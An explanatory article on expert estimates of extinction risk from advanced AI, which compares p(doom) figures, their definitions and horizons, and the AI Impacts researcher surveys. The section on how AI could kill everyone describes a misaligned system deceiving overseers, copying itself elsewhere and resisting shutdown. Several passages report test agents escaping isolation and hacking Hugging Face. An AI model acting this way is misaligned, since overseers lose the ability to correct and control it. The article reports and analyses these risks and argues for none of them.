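# Expert Estimates of Extinction Risk from Advanced AI and the Comparison with Engineering Safety Standards

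## What the estimates claim and what they are compared with

Expert estimates of extinction risk from artificial intelligence are the probabilities that researchers, company heads and forecasters give for AI killing all humans or taking control of their future. The estimates range from zero to near certainty. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and 2024 Nobel laureate, gives 10 to 20 percent. The estimates reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. His colleague Evan Hubinger backed him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 percent. Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment-science team, which works on making AI systems behave as their makers intend.

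The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing still does not know how to make it safe. Axios added that almost nobody would tolerate such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

In a 2023 New York Times essay, *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin asked whether readers would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa (2023) objected the next day that flight safety rests on data and well-understood physics, while nothing comparable supports the AI figures.

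In the 2023 version of the analogy, the suspect plane was the one at the gate, while in the Axios version it is a plane that Boeing has yet to build. The Axios version is closer to what Hubinger claimed. According to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*, he considers today's models low risk and fears future ones that improve themselves repeatedly. The counterpart of refusing to board would therefore be to hold back the next generation until somebody can show that it is safe. The analogy is limited, because staying at home protects a passenger from a plane crash but not from a danger to everyone. If the AI estimates are comparable to a Boeing engineer's estimate of a crash, they seem to call for the treatment an unsafe aircraft gets. It is disputed whether they are comparable and whether grounding follows.

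### How AI could kill everyone

Hubinger and Coxon worry that extinction could come through loss of control. Developers train AI systems rather than writing their goals line by line, and nobody can yet guarantee that training produces the intended goals. A system with some other goal has reason to stay switched on and gather resources, because both help with almost any goal. Overseers can correct such a system while it is weaker than they are. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual tasks, could deceive them, copy itself elsewhere and resist shutdown. People might then die because they stood in its way or because it took the resources they need to live. If AI systems design their own successors, overseers may have little time to notice any of this. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher and sceptic, argues that a machine will have no drive to preserve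 itself unless someone programs one in. *Here's how AI could kill us all*, an Axios article, cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report for the judgement that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. However, they already have some of the abilities a takeover would require. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped to the internet and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A takeover would also require long-range planning and the ability to withstand a determined shutdown.

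People could misuse AI to cause a catastrophe even if the AI obeyed them. It could lower the skill needed to design a biological weapon or cripple power and water systems, which a hostile group or government could exploit. Causing extinction this way would be much harder than causing mass death, since a weapon would have to reach every isolated population and its users would have to want their own deaths or cause them by mistake. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, published a breakdown in 2023 that gives some idea of the proportions. He estimated a 20 percent chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* shows that 11 of those 20 points came from AI takeover and 9 from other causes, such as more destructive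 war or terrorism.

### One word for several events

These figures are usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". The term seems to go back to a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the early discussion of AI risk took place. Tyler asked why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), by which he meant doom from any cause. He objected to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had mentioned a probability of 0.5 in a book on humanity's prospects, and to the atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock. Few people used the term until 2023, when the release of OpenAI's GPT-4 and public warnings from Hinton and others brought it into the press. By October 2026 the economist Tim Harford was calling it "suddenly mainstream", though he is critical of it in *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford 2026). The term now refers to doom from AI, but its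 users have never agreed on what counts as doom.

Three events need separating:

- **Extinction** is the death of all humans.
- **Takeover**, or disempowerment, means that humans permanently lose control over their future, whether or not they die.
- **Catastrophe**, in the forecasting studies that use the word, is the death of more than 10 percent of the people alive within a five-year period.

A sudden extinction is also a catastrophe, but a takeover may be neither. Many writers also use "doom" interchangeably with "existential catastrophe", which the philosopher Toby Ord defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. That definition covers a takeover after which everybody lives on in comfort.

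An invented expert, Lena, illustrates how much the estimate depends on the choice. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence by 2100 and, if somebody does, a 40 percent chance of an AI takeover before the century ends. If a takeover happens, she gives a 25 percent chance that everyone dies within a few years, a 25 percent chance that more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone dies in that time, and a 50 percent chance that people live on under the AI's rule. She also gives a 4 percent chance to a disaster without a takeover, in which people use AI to kill more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone.

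| Event by 2100 | Lena's probability | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 |
| Catastrophe | 14% | (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5) + 0.04 |
| Takeover | 20% | 0.5 × 0.4 |

Lena's beliefs are the same in all three rows. If a reporter asks for her p(doom), she can honestly give any of the three numbers, and the largest is four times the smallest.

The same is true of real estimates. In the same 2023 breakdown, Christiano gave 22 percent for an AI takeover, 20 percent for the death of most humans within ten years of building powerful AI, and 46 percent for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future by then. Any of these figures could appear in a headline, but none is a probability of extinction, since some humans could survive each outcome.

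When people use the same term for different outcomes, they can miss that they agree or that they disagree. In the comments under King (2024), *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a reader describes Alice and Bob, who both think AI takeover is very likely but don't much expect it to kill people. Alice means takeover and says 90 percent. Bob means extinction, so he says 5 percent and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that Bob thinks takeover is unlikely, when he actually expects it and accepts it as a consequence of building AI. A contributor to *Taboo P(doom)* gives the reverse case, in which two people give the same figure, but one fears that AI will kill everyone and the other fears a slow loss of power in which nobody dies. They would probably want different precautions.

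### Deadlines and conditions

An estimate also needs a horizon, the period it covers. King lists uses of p(doom) that range from the next five to ten years to the next 80 to 200, and he notes that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently sets no time limit. The probability cannot fall as the period lengthens, so the same person may consistently give a low figure for ten years and a high one for two centuries.

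Some press coverage of the September statements confused their time horizons. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) turned this into a more than 10 percent chance that everyone is dead by the next football World Cup. Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) quoted Hubinger correctly but used "by 2030" a few lines later. The error probably comes from a post by Coxon, reproduced in Axios's *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon warned that AI could kill us all "by the end of the decade" but gave no percentage.

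The slip more than doubles the claim. If a 10 percent risk over ten years ran at an even rate, the share that fell within the first four years would be

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(4/10) ≈ 0.04,

or about 4 percent. The even rate is only an assumption, of course. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2028 would load the risk into the early years, and someone who expects it in 2035 would put almost none of it before 2030.

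Conditional estimates cause a similar confusion. A conditional estimate assumes that something else happens first, most often that somebody builds superintelligence. Lena puts the chance of takeover at 40 percent if superintelligence is built and 20 percent overall, because she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that anyone builds it this century. The overall probability equals the conditional probability times the probability of the condition, plus the probability that the condition fails and the outcome happens anyway. For Lena the second part is zero, because she thinks nothing short of superintelligence could take over.

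In his comment on the September alarm, Christiano wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that if this happens most people could die. He gave no probability that people will build it this way, and he treated losing control and most people dying as separate outcomes. Turning the comment into a p(doom) therefore requires numbers he didn't give.

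Some estimates also depend on what people do about the danger. In a 2023 exchange on LessWrong, Christiano put the chance that AI systems built by humans would take over at 15 percent, allowing for the efforts people will actually make to prevent it, and at something like 50 percent if nobody made any. He added that "no effort" was hard to define and perhaps not coherent. Two people who agree about how dangerous the technology is could therefore give figures that differ threefold because only one of them expects a competent response. King makes a related point that people who argue over an overall figure may really disagree about whether present methods can reach human-level AI at all, or about how hard it is to align a superintelligence, and a listener cannot tell which from a single number.

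### Credence and frequency

Even when the event, time horizon and conditions are fixed, a percentage can be either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is how often something has happened in many similar cases, while a credence is how strongly someone believes something without a record of past cases to support it.

Some probabilities are frequencies, such as the rate of road deaths. HuffPost's Greek article *Η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη θα μας αφανίσει;* ("Will AI wipe us out?") divides the more than one million people who die on the world's roads each year by a population of about eight billion and gets roughly 0.01 percent. Anyone can check the count and repeat the calculation, though the result is a poor guide to any one driver's risk, which depends on where and how much they drive. Other probabilities need no count because the rules of a game fix them. A ticket in the British National Lottery,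 for example, has about one chance in 4.9 of winning some prize.

AI has never caused an extinction, so the probability cannot be calculated from past frequency, and no fixed rules determine it as they would in a game of chance. Someone who gives a p(doom) of 20 percent is about as confident of doom as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of five. As the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* puts it, the figure does not mean that doom has happened in 20 percent of similar cases. Such an estimate can be sincere and rest on good reasons, but two people with the same information may hold different credences without either having made an error in arithmetic, and the number alone does not show how much thought went into it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) warn policymakers that these probabilities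 are "not the result of a validated model or method".

### Two kinds of safety margin

In engineering, "safety margin" can mean a factor of safety or a tolerable failure probability. A factor of safety is the ratio of the load a structure can bear to the greatest load its designers expect, so a beam with a factor of two can hold twice that expected load. This ratio does not by itself determine how often such beams fail. A tolerable failure probability is the highest chance of a given harm that a regulator or code accepts, and for aircraft and reactors it is far below one in ten. An AI estimate is a probability, so it can be compared with a tolerable failure probability but not with a factor of safety.

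## Hinton's 10 to 20 percent and the figures other experts have given

Hinton's 10 to 20 percent is one of the best-known p(doom) estimates. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. He left Google in 2023 and has publicly warned about AI since. He has given the same range since 2024, but the event and time period it refers to have varied between interviews.

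### Hinton's statements from 2023 to 2026

When Hinton first raised the alarm, he said in the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation* that "nobody really knows what's going to happen." By late 2024 he had put the chance of a catastrophic outcome for humanity at 10 percent.

Hinton said in 2024 that he actually put the existential threat above 50 percent, but didn't usually say so because other people thought it was lower. He said 10 to 20 percent was a plausible figure that allowed for the opinions of everybody he knew. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, quotes the higher figure without the adjustment. Hinton's public figure is therefore a compromise between his own judgement and that of less worried colleagues. One of them is probably LeCun, his friend and former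 postdoctoral researcher. If so, anyone who averages Hinton's range with LeCun's much lower estimate counts LeCun's scepticism twice.

In December 2024 Hinton gave the range on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme. The Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported it as a 10 to 20 percent chance of human extinction within three decades, up from his earlier 10 percent. A Greek report of the interview instead described it as the chance of catastrophic consequences for humanity. According to that report, Hinton said that he had not particularly revised his estimate. He agreed that the odds were, if anything, rising only after the programme's host, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, suggested it.

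On CBS in April 2025, Hinton gave a "10% to 20% chance that these things will take over" (quoted in Nolan 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says AI is like a cute tiger cub*). He called this a "wild guess" and said he was in the unfortunate position of agreeing with Elon Musk. Two months later, on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, he used the same range for extinction, saying he often gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out" and that this is "just gut" (transcript, The Singju Post).

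The probabilities of takeover and extinction should differ if people could survive a takeover, as they often do in Lena's scenarios. Hinton may see little difference between the two events. He told the Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* that if humanity lost control of a superintelligence, "then we are history", according to Heute's *Nobelpreisträger schockt* ("Nobel laureate shocks"). If he expects nearly every takeover to end in extinction, he can consistently use one range for both.

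In September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire, a presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight*, asked Hinton whether he believed there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade, as Hubinger had just claimed. Hinton replied that nobody knew how to estimate it but that 10 percent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", NDTV Profit reported. He was endorsing somebody else's number, and its horizon was a third as long as the one on Radio 4. If a 10 percent risk per decade ran at an even rate, it would come to

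1 − (1 − 0.10)³ ≈ 0.27

over thirty years, or 27 percent, which is above the range he gave in 2024. He may have grown more worried, or he may now expect most of the danger to fall within the next ten years. There is some evidence that he expects it sooner. In Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) ("Perhaps in 10 years or less"), Hinton says that he used to think in terms of 30 to 50 years, then 10 to 20, and now perhaps 10 or fewer. Infobae's headline treats this as a forecast about extinction. He was probably talking about the arrival of superintelligence, since six weeks later, in Vienna, he called ten years a good estimate for that.

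Hinton told *Die Presse* that humanity has an 80 to 90 percent chance of surviving, which implies the same 10 to 20 percent risk. In October he told *The Telegraph* that humanity would be "toast" unless developers make AI systems that care about people, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*. That statement is conditional and includes no probability.

He told *The Guardian* that he doesn't consider himself a doomer but thinks humanity may turn out to have been better off without AI, according to the Hungarian news site 444's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026) ("Expects the first global AI sabotage within 14 months"). He also said that an AI "Chernobyl" could come by the end of 2027, such as a worldwide power cut or a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. He thinks people would recover from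 it and that it might finally bring world leaders to their senses.

### Hinton's reasoning

Hinton's main argument is that people have never had to control anything more intelligent than themselves. On Radio 4 he said that, next to powerful AI, "we'll be the three-year-olds". The only example he knows of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother. He therefore suggested giving AI something like maternal instincts at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, according to uncutnews.ch's *Der „Pate der KI“ warnt vor superintelligenten Maschinen* ("The 'godfather of AI' warns of superintelligent machines"). But developers have no reliable method for making a superintelligence care about people the way a mother already cares about her baby. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reported that Hinton told *Newsnight* it would be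 "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1 percent.

According to Hinton, LeCun's answer is that people will build these machines and make them obedient. A three-year-old cannot design its parents to obey. The main disagreement is over how reliably developers can give an AI the goals they intend.

The lack of precedent is a reason to doubt confident predictions in either direction. On CBS, Hinton said that the probability of a takeover was very likely more than 1 percent and very likely less than 99. On the podcast he called both LeCun's confidence that people will stay in control and Yudkowsky's certainty that they won't "extreme", then said he didn't know where in between to put the probability. That argument is consistent with anything from 2 to 98 percent, so it can't be the source of his 10 to 20 percent. He reaches the narrower range by allowing for his colleagues' views, and it would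 presumably be different if he knew different people.

Hinton told journalists in Vienna on 23 October 2026 that his number makes clear that extinction is a serious possibility and also means that "we will probably be fine if we do the right thing", according to News.at's *Nobelpreisträger Hinton*. He contrasted his view with those of deniers who say zero and prophets of doom who say 99 percent. The range therefore depends in part on what people do. He wants governments to control AI at least as strictly as new medicines, and he would presumably give a lower figure if he expected them to.

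### Jensen Huang's objection

Huang is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips most AI companies use to train their models. In September 2026 he told CBS that there was a 0 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2030, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What did Jensen Huang say about AI ending the world by 2030?*. He didn't call AI risk-free, and he said its development must never come at the expense of safety.

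On 23 September Huang attacked Hinton's figure on Ezra Klein's podcast. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Klein asked him about Hinton's 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes "societal collapse", which is yet another outcome. Huang answered that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that "just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." He also called such predictions hurtful, saying they could put young people off college by making them expect AI to take the jobs they were studying for.

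Hinton had already conceded that the number isn't a scientific measurement. In August he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" and giving a gut feeling, Axios reported. Huang thinks people should stop making these predictions. Hinton replied on CNN in October that Huang's confidence was misplaced, because nobody can accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed before, according to Geo News (2026). This is a fair reply, since Huang's estimate of zero isn't based on a validated model either.

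Their figures also cover different periods. Huang's ends in 2030, while the 10 percent that Hinton accepted on *Newsnight* runs to 2036. Someone sure that nobody would build superintelligence before 2031 could agree with both. Huang's claim is also easier to defend than a zero for the century, because it has to hold for only about four years and today's systems cannot cause a loss of control. But a probability of zero allows for no surprises, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents surprised their developers by breaking into Hugging Face.

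Huang also argued that the doomers' track record is "literally horrible". That record is a poor guide to the chance of extinction, because nobody would survive to note a correct forecast. Every extinction forecast people can look back on has therefore failed, however large or small the danger was. A forecaster who wrongly predicts a disaster by a certain date still deserves less trust afterwards.

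### Coxon's resignation

The claim that Derbyshire put to Hinton had appeared on X the day before. On 8 September Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced there that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but believed they must build superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly.

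He also claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made it easier for American companies to agree to slow down. He wrote that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do. *Will AI kill us all* (Klainerman, 2026) reports that the thread had more than 170 million views within days.

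Hubinger, who gave the estimate of more than 10 percent in a reply to this thread, added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers, also backed Coxon. Marks says in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* that developers believe AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years, and that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

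Anthropic declined to comment on the posts. Its August risk assessment had described the risk of catastrophic harm as low, though with less confidence than before. That doesn't contradict Hubinger, who is worried about future models. Coxon also distinguished between current and future models. He told CNN that there was no risk of extinction "right now" because current models aren't intelligent enough to outsmart people, but he expects this to change quickly. He told *The Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, and told *WIRED* that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity", according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

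The episode is good evidence that some people who build these systems sincerely fear them, but weaker evidence of how common that fear is, because neither Coxon nor Marks gave a count. People who worry about AI may also be more likely to take jobs in alignment, in which case alignment teams would contain many worried people whatever the true risk. Hubinger's posts include no calculation behind his figure.

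### Commercial interests

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the posts. She said some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing", because Anthropic and OpenAI were approaching stock-market listings. A company can benefit if investors believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous. Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt, and it would be unusual for a stunt to involve one employee resigning and another saying that the company has no plan for controlling what it is trying to build.

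Huang suggested that the people who promote extreme warnings want attention or have political goals. He also suspects that companies ask for new AI rules to escape responsibilities under existing law. Hinton told CNN that Nvidia has a commercial interest in rapid AI development. Nvidia's latest quarterly revenue was 96.2 billion dollars, more than double that of a year earlier. Huang responds that Nvidia's value would suffer if people didn't deploy AI safely. That is probably true of ordinary accidents, but Nvidia has less incentive to worry about a risk that most of its customers don't believe in.

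Hinton no longer works for Google. He joked in Vienna that the press had made a good story of his leaving to speak freely, when he had also wanted to retire. Readers who discount Huang's estimate of zero because he sells chips have just as much reason to be wary of estimates from people at Anthropic. LeCun also has a stake in the industry, as he founded an AI company. Trusting only people without such a stake would exclude many of the experts who know the systems best.

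### Other experts' figures

The table gives thirteen other experts' estimates, including two from Christiano. Each date is when the expert gave the estimate, except that "by September 2026" marks a figure Axios quoted that month without saying when the expert gave it.

| Expert | Figure | Event | Horizon and condition | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | None | By September 2026 | Axios |
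| Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety | Above 80% | "Doom" | None | 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project | 70% | "AI doom" | None | 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 50% | AI wipes everyone out | No time limit | 2024 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within ten years of powerful AI, if someone builds it | 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
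| Paul Christiano | 20% | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI, if someone builds it | 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None | 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | About 20% | Krakovna herself dies from AI | Before 2100 | 2023 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Elon Musk | About 20% | "Doom" | None | By September 2026 | Axios |
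| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | None | By September 2026 | Axios |
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | 2011 | If Anyone Builds It |
| Evan Hubinger | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | September 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Yann LeCun | No number; "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust | "Doom" | None | By September 2026 | Axios |
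| Jensen Huang | 0% | AI wipes out humanity | By 2030 | September 2026 | Attack of the Fanboy |

Christiano, Bengio, Krakovna and Musk have all given figures of about 20 percent, but it isn't clear that any two of them were estimating the same thing. Krakovna gave hers when an interviewer asked how likely she was to die from AI before 2100. Her answer could be higher than her estimate of the risk of human extinction, because she could die in a disaster that most people survive, or lower, because she might die of something else first.

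Some experts' estimates have also changed sharply or span a wide range. Hendrycks said in 2023 that his p(doom) had been about 20 percent two years earlier, so it had roughly quadrupled. Legg's range runs from 5 to 50 percent, and he said he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Jan Leike, who now co-leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in 2023 only that his estimate was more than 10 percent and less than 90. Others are more certain. Kokotajlo, for example, thought that people who put the risk below about 20 percent were "being very unreasonable". Most of Hinton's range falls below that figure.

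Yudkowsky isn't in the table because he gives no simple percentage. His claim, as reported in IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, is that everyone dies if companies build superhuman AI with present methods. Hinton has described Yudkowsky as 99.999 percent confident, but *If Anyone Builds It* calls that an "insane degree of confidence" and denies that he holds it.

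On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares object to single p(doom) figures. One person may give a high figure because they think the world cannot prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think the world could prevent it but won't. If listeners assume everyone means that prevention is impossible, they may give up on preventing a disaster that could be avoided. Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer several probabilities, each assuming a different response from society. They also think even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field.

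The high and low estimates differ largely because experts disagree about whether AI will start to improve itself without human help. Hinton thinks the process has begun, because AI systems already write code for Anthropic and design AI chips. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman is doubtful, and calls it irresponsible to predict that human-level AI will soon kill everyone. He accepts that some systems already improve parts of their own machinery. AlphaEvolve, for example, alters algorithms used to train the model it runs on. But these systems pursue objectives that people set, and he thinks fundamental design changes will remain human work for the foreseeable future. He compares the problem to making a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where researchers have made many of the components but have not got them to sustain one another.

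If Klainerman is right, estimates for the next ten years should fall, and Hubinger's would probably fall furthest, since his concern is self-improving AI. The risk wouldn't disappear, because human researchers might still build a superintelligence step by step. Klainerman gives no probability, so it is hard to tell how much he and Hubinger disagree, since a person who thinks self-improvement unlikely can still give it a one in ten chance.

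The table is not a fair sample of expert opinion. Eight of its fourteen rows come from *If Anyone Builds It*, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone. All the researchers quoted on the page signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Experts who think the risk is negligible are less likely to give a number, as LeCun's row illustrates.

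## What surveys of AI researchers found

Everyone in that table chose to give an opinion in public. A survey can also reach people who keep quiet, if its organisers pick a group in advance and write to everyone in it. The best-known such survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the researcher Katja Grace has led four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a page from AI Impacts, the research project Grace runs, lists 352 participants in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

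### Who took part and what they answered

The organisers write to people who have recently published in leading venues for AI research. They used two venues up to 2022 and six in 2023. In 2023 they sent 20,066 emails, of which 18,459 went to working addresses, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). About 15 percent of those people took part. To encourage participation, the organisers announced the survey beforehand, sent many reminders and spent about 100,000 dollars on payments of 50 dollars each. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk.

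The fourth round took place in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It isn't only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") reports that the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, about 10 percent. After they removed replies from people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained. The answers predate the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, so they can't show whether either event changed researchers' minds.

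Each respondent got one of three versions of the extinction question at random. About half estimated how likely it is that future progress in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. A quarter got the same question limited to the next 100 years. The remaining quarter estimated how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would lead to the same result.

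All three versions of the question combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. Lena, the invented expert who gives extinction 5 percent and takeover 20 percent, would have to answer at least 20 percent. A survey figure is therefore not the probability that everyone dies, and readers can't tell from it how much of the total is extinction.

Every respondent also got a question about "high-level machine intelligence", which the survey defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were asked to assume that such machines exist and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

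### The 2023 answers

Among the 1,321 researchers who answered the general question in 2023, the median estimate was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent, so about one researcher in twenty gave 70 percent or more.

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. The two can differ widely, as they would if ten researchers answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70 percent. The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 percent, and the two highest answers account for 120 of the 163 points. If the highest answer rose from 70 to 95 percent, the mean would rise to 18.8 percent and the median would not change. Low answers can't fully offset the high ones, because a probability can't go below zero.

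The median, 5 percent, shows what a typical researcher thinks. The mean, 16.2 percent, is the risk someone would believe in, on average, if they adopted a randomly chosen respondent's estimate. The mean reflects the estimates of the one in twenty respondents who put the risk at 70 percent or more, which the median leaves out. But readers may take the mean for a common answer, when most respondents gave less. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* called the 5 percent median a mean, which makes the researchers seem far more united in thinking the risk small than they were.

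### The 2024 answers

The median answer to the general question was 10 percent in 2024, double the year before, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| General question, median | 5% | 10% |
| General question, mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 41–51%, depending on the version | 51%, all three versions together |
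| Year by which high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of being feasible | 2047 | 2042 |

The doubling of the median from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent in 2024 makes the change in responses look larger than it was. People tend to answer this sort of question in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 without taking a value in between. A little under half of those who got the general question gave 10 percent or more in 2023, and at least half did in 2024, so a shift of a tenth of the sample or less was probably enough to double the median. The drop in the response rate could also explain some of the rise, if the people who stopped answering were less worried than those who continued.

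The disagreement was as wide as before. The political writer Richard Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the median estimate in 2024 was 10 percent, with a quarter of the researchers putting the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 25 percent or more. He concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". That is a fair description of their views on the size of the risk, but it is too strong as a claim about whether the risk deserves any attention, because only a minority put it below 1 percent.

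### Whether worried people were more likely to answer

Even in 2023, about 85 percent of the people invited didn't take part. If people who fear AI were more likely to respond, the published figures overstate how worried the field is. Grace answers this and other objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly with data from 2023.

Her first reply is that a 15 percent response rate is normal. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26 percent, and its results suggest a rate of about 10 percent for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A survey with a normal response rate can still have a biased sample, so this reply does little to show that the sample is unbiased.

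Her other replies are better. Most people who opened the survey couldn't have known that extinction would come up. About 15 percent of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Among those who answered at least one question, 95 percent reached the end. If the topic put people off, more of them should have left when they got to it.

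The most convincing check uses a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3 percent chose the top answer, "a great deal", which is presumably the answer people who work on AI safety would choose. Grace found that the median among people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" was also 5 percent. Safety enthusiasts therefore can't be the reason the median is as high as it is, even if they were more likely to fill in the survey.

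The check doesn't cover people who never opened the email, and the organisers can compare them with respondents only on things like sex and education. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average and expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to respond, but they gave higher extinction figures. These biases are fairly small and affect the figures in different directions. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented as well, at least in 2024, because their employers now publish less in the venues that the organisers draw names from. If Marks is right that senior people at these companies are especially worried, including more of them would raise the figures.

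### How much the wording matters

In 2023, the organisers randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer was 5 percent for the general version and 10 percent for the version about loss of control. But loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. No individual was inconsistent, because each saw only one version. Since the versions were assigned at random, the groups should have held much the same views, and the difference must come almost entirely from the wording. Naming a particular way for things to go wrong probably makes it easier to imagine.

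The median was 5 percent for both the version with a 100-year limit and the version with no limit. Those answers could be consistent if researchers think AI will either destroy us within 100 years or not at all. They may also have paid little attention to the deadline.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reports a mean probability of 9 percent for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", one of five outcomes respondents were asked about, compared with 16.2 percent for the general question about extinction or disempowerment. The 9 percent figure should have been the higher of the two, because "extremely bad" is at least as broad as extinction or disempowerment and respondents had to suppose that machines had already surpassed human workers at everything. The most likely reason it was lower is that respondents had to divide 100 percent among five outcomes, four of which were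 not disasters, while the general question asked only about the disaster.

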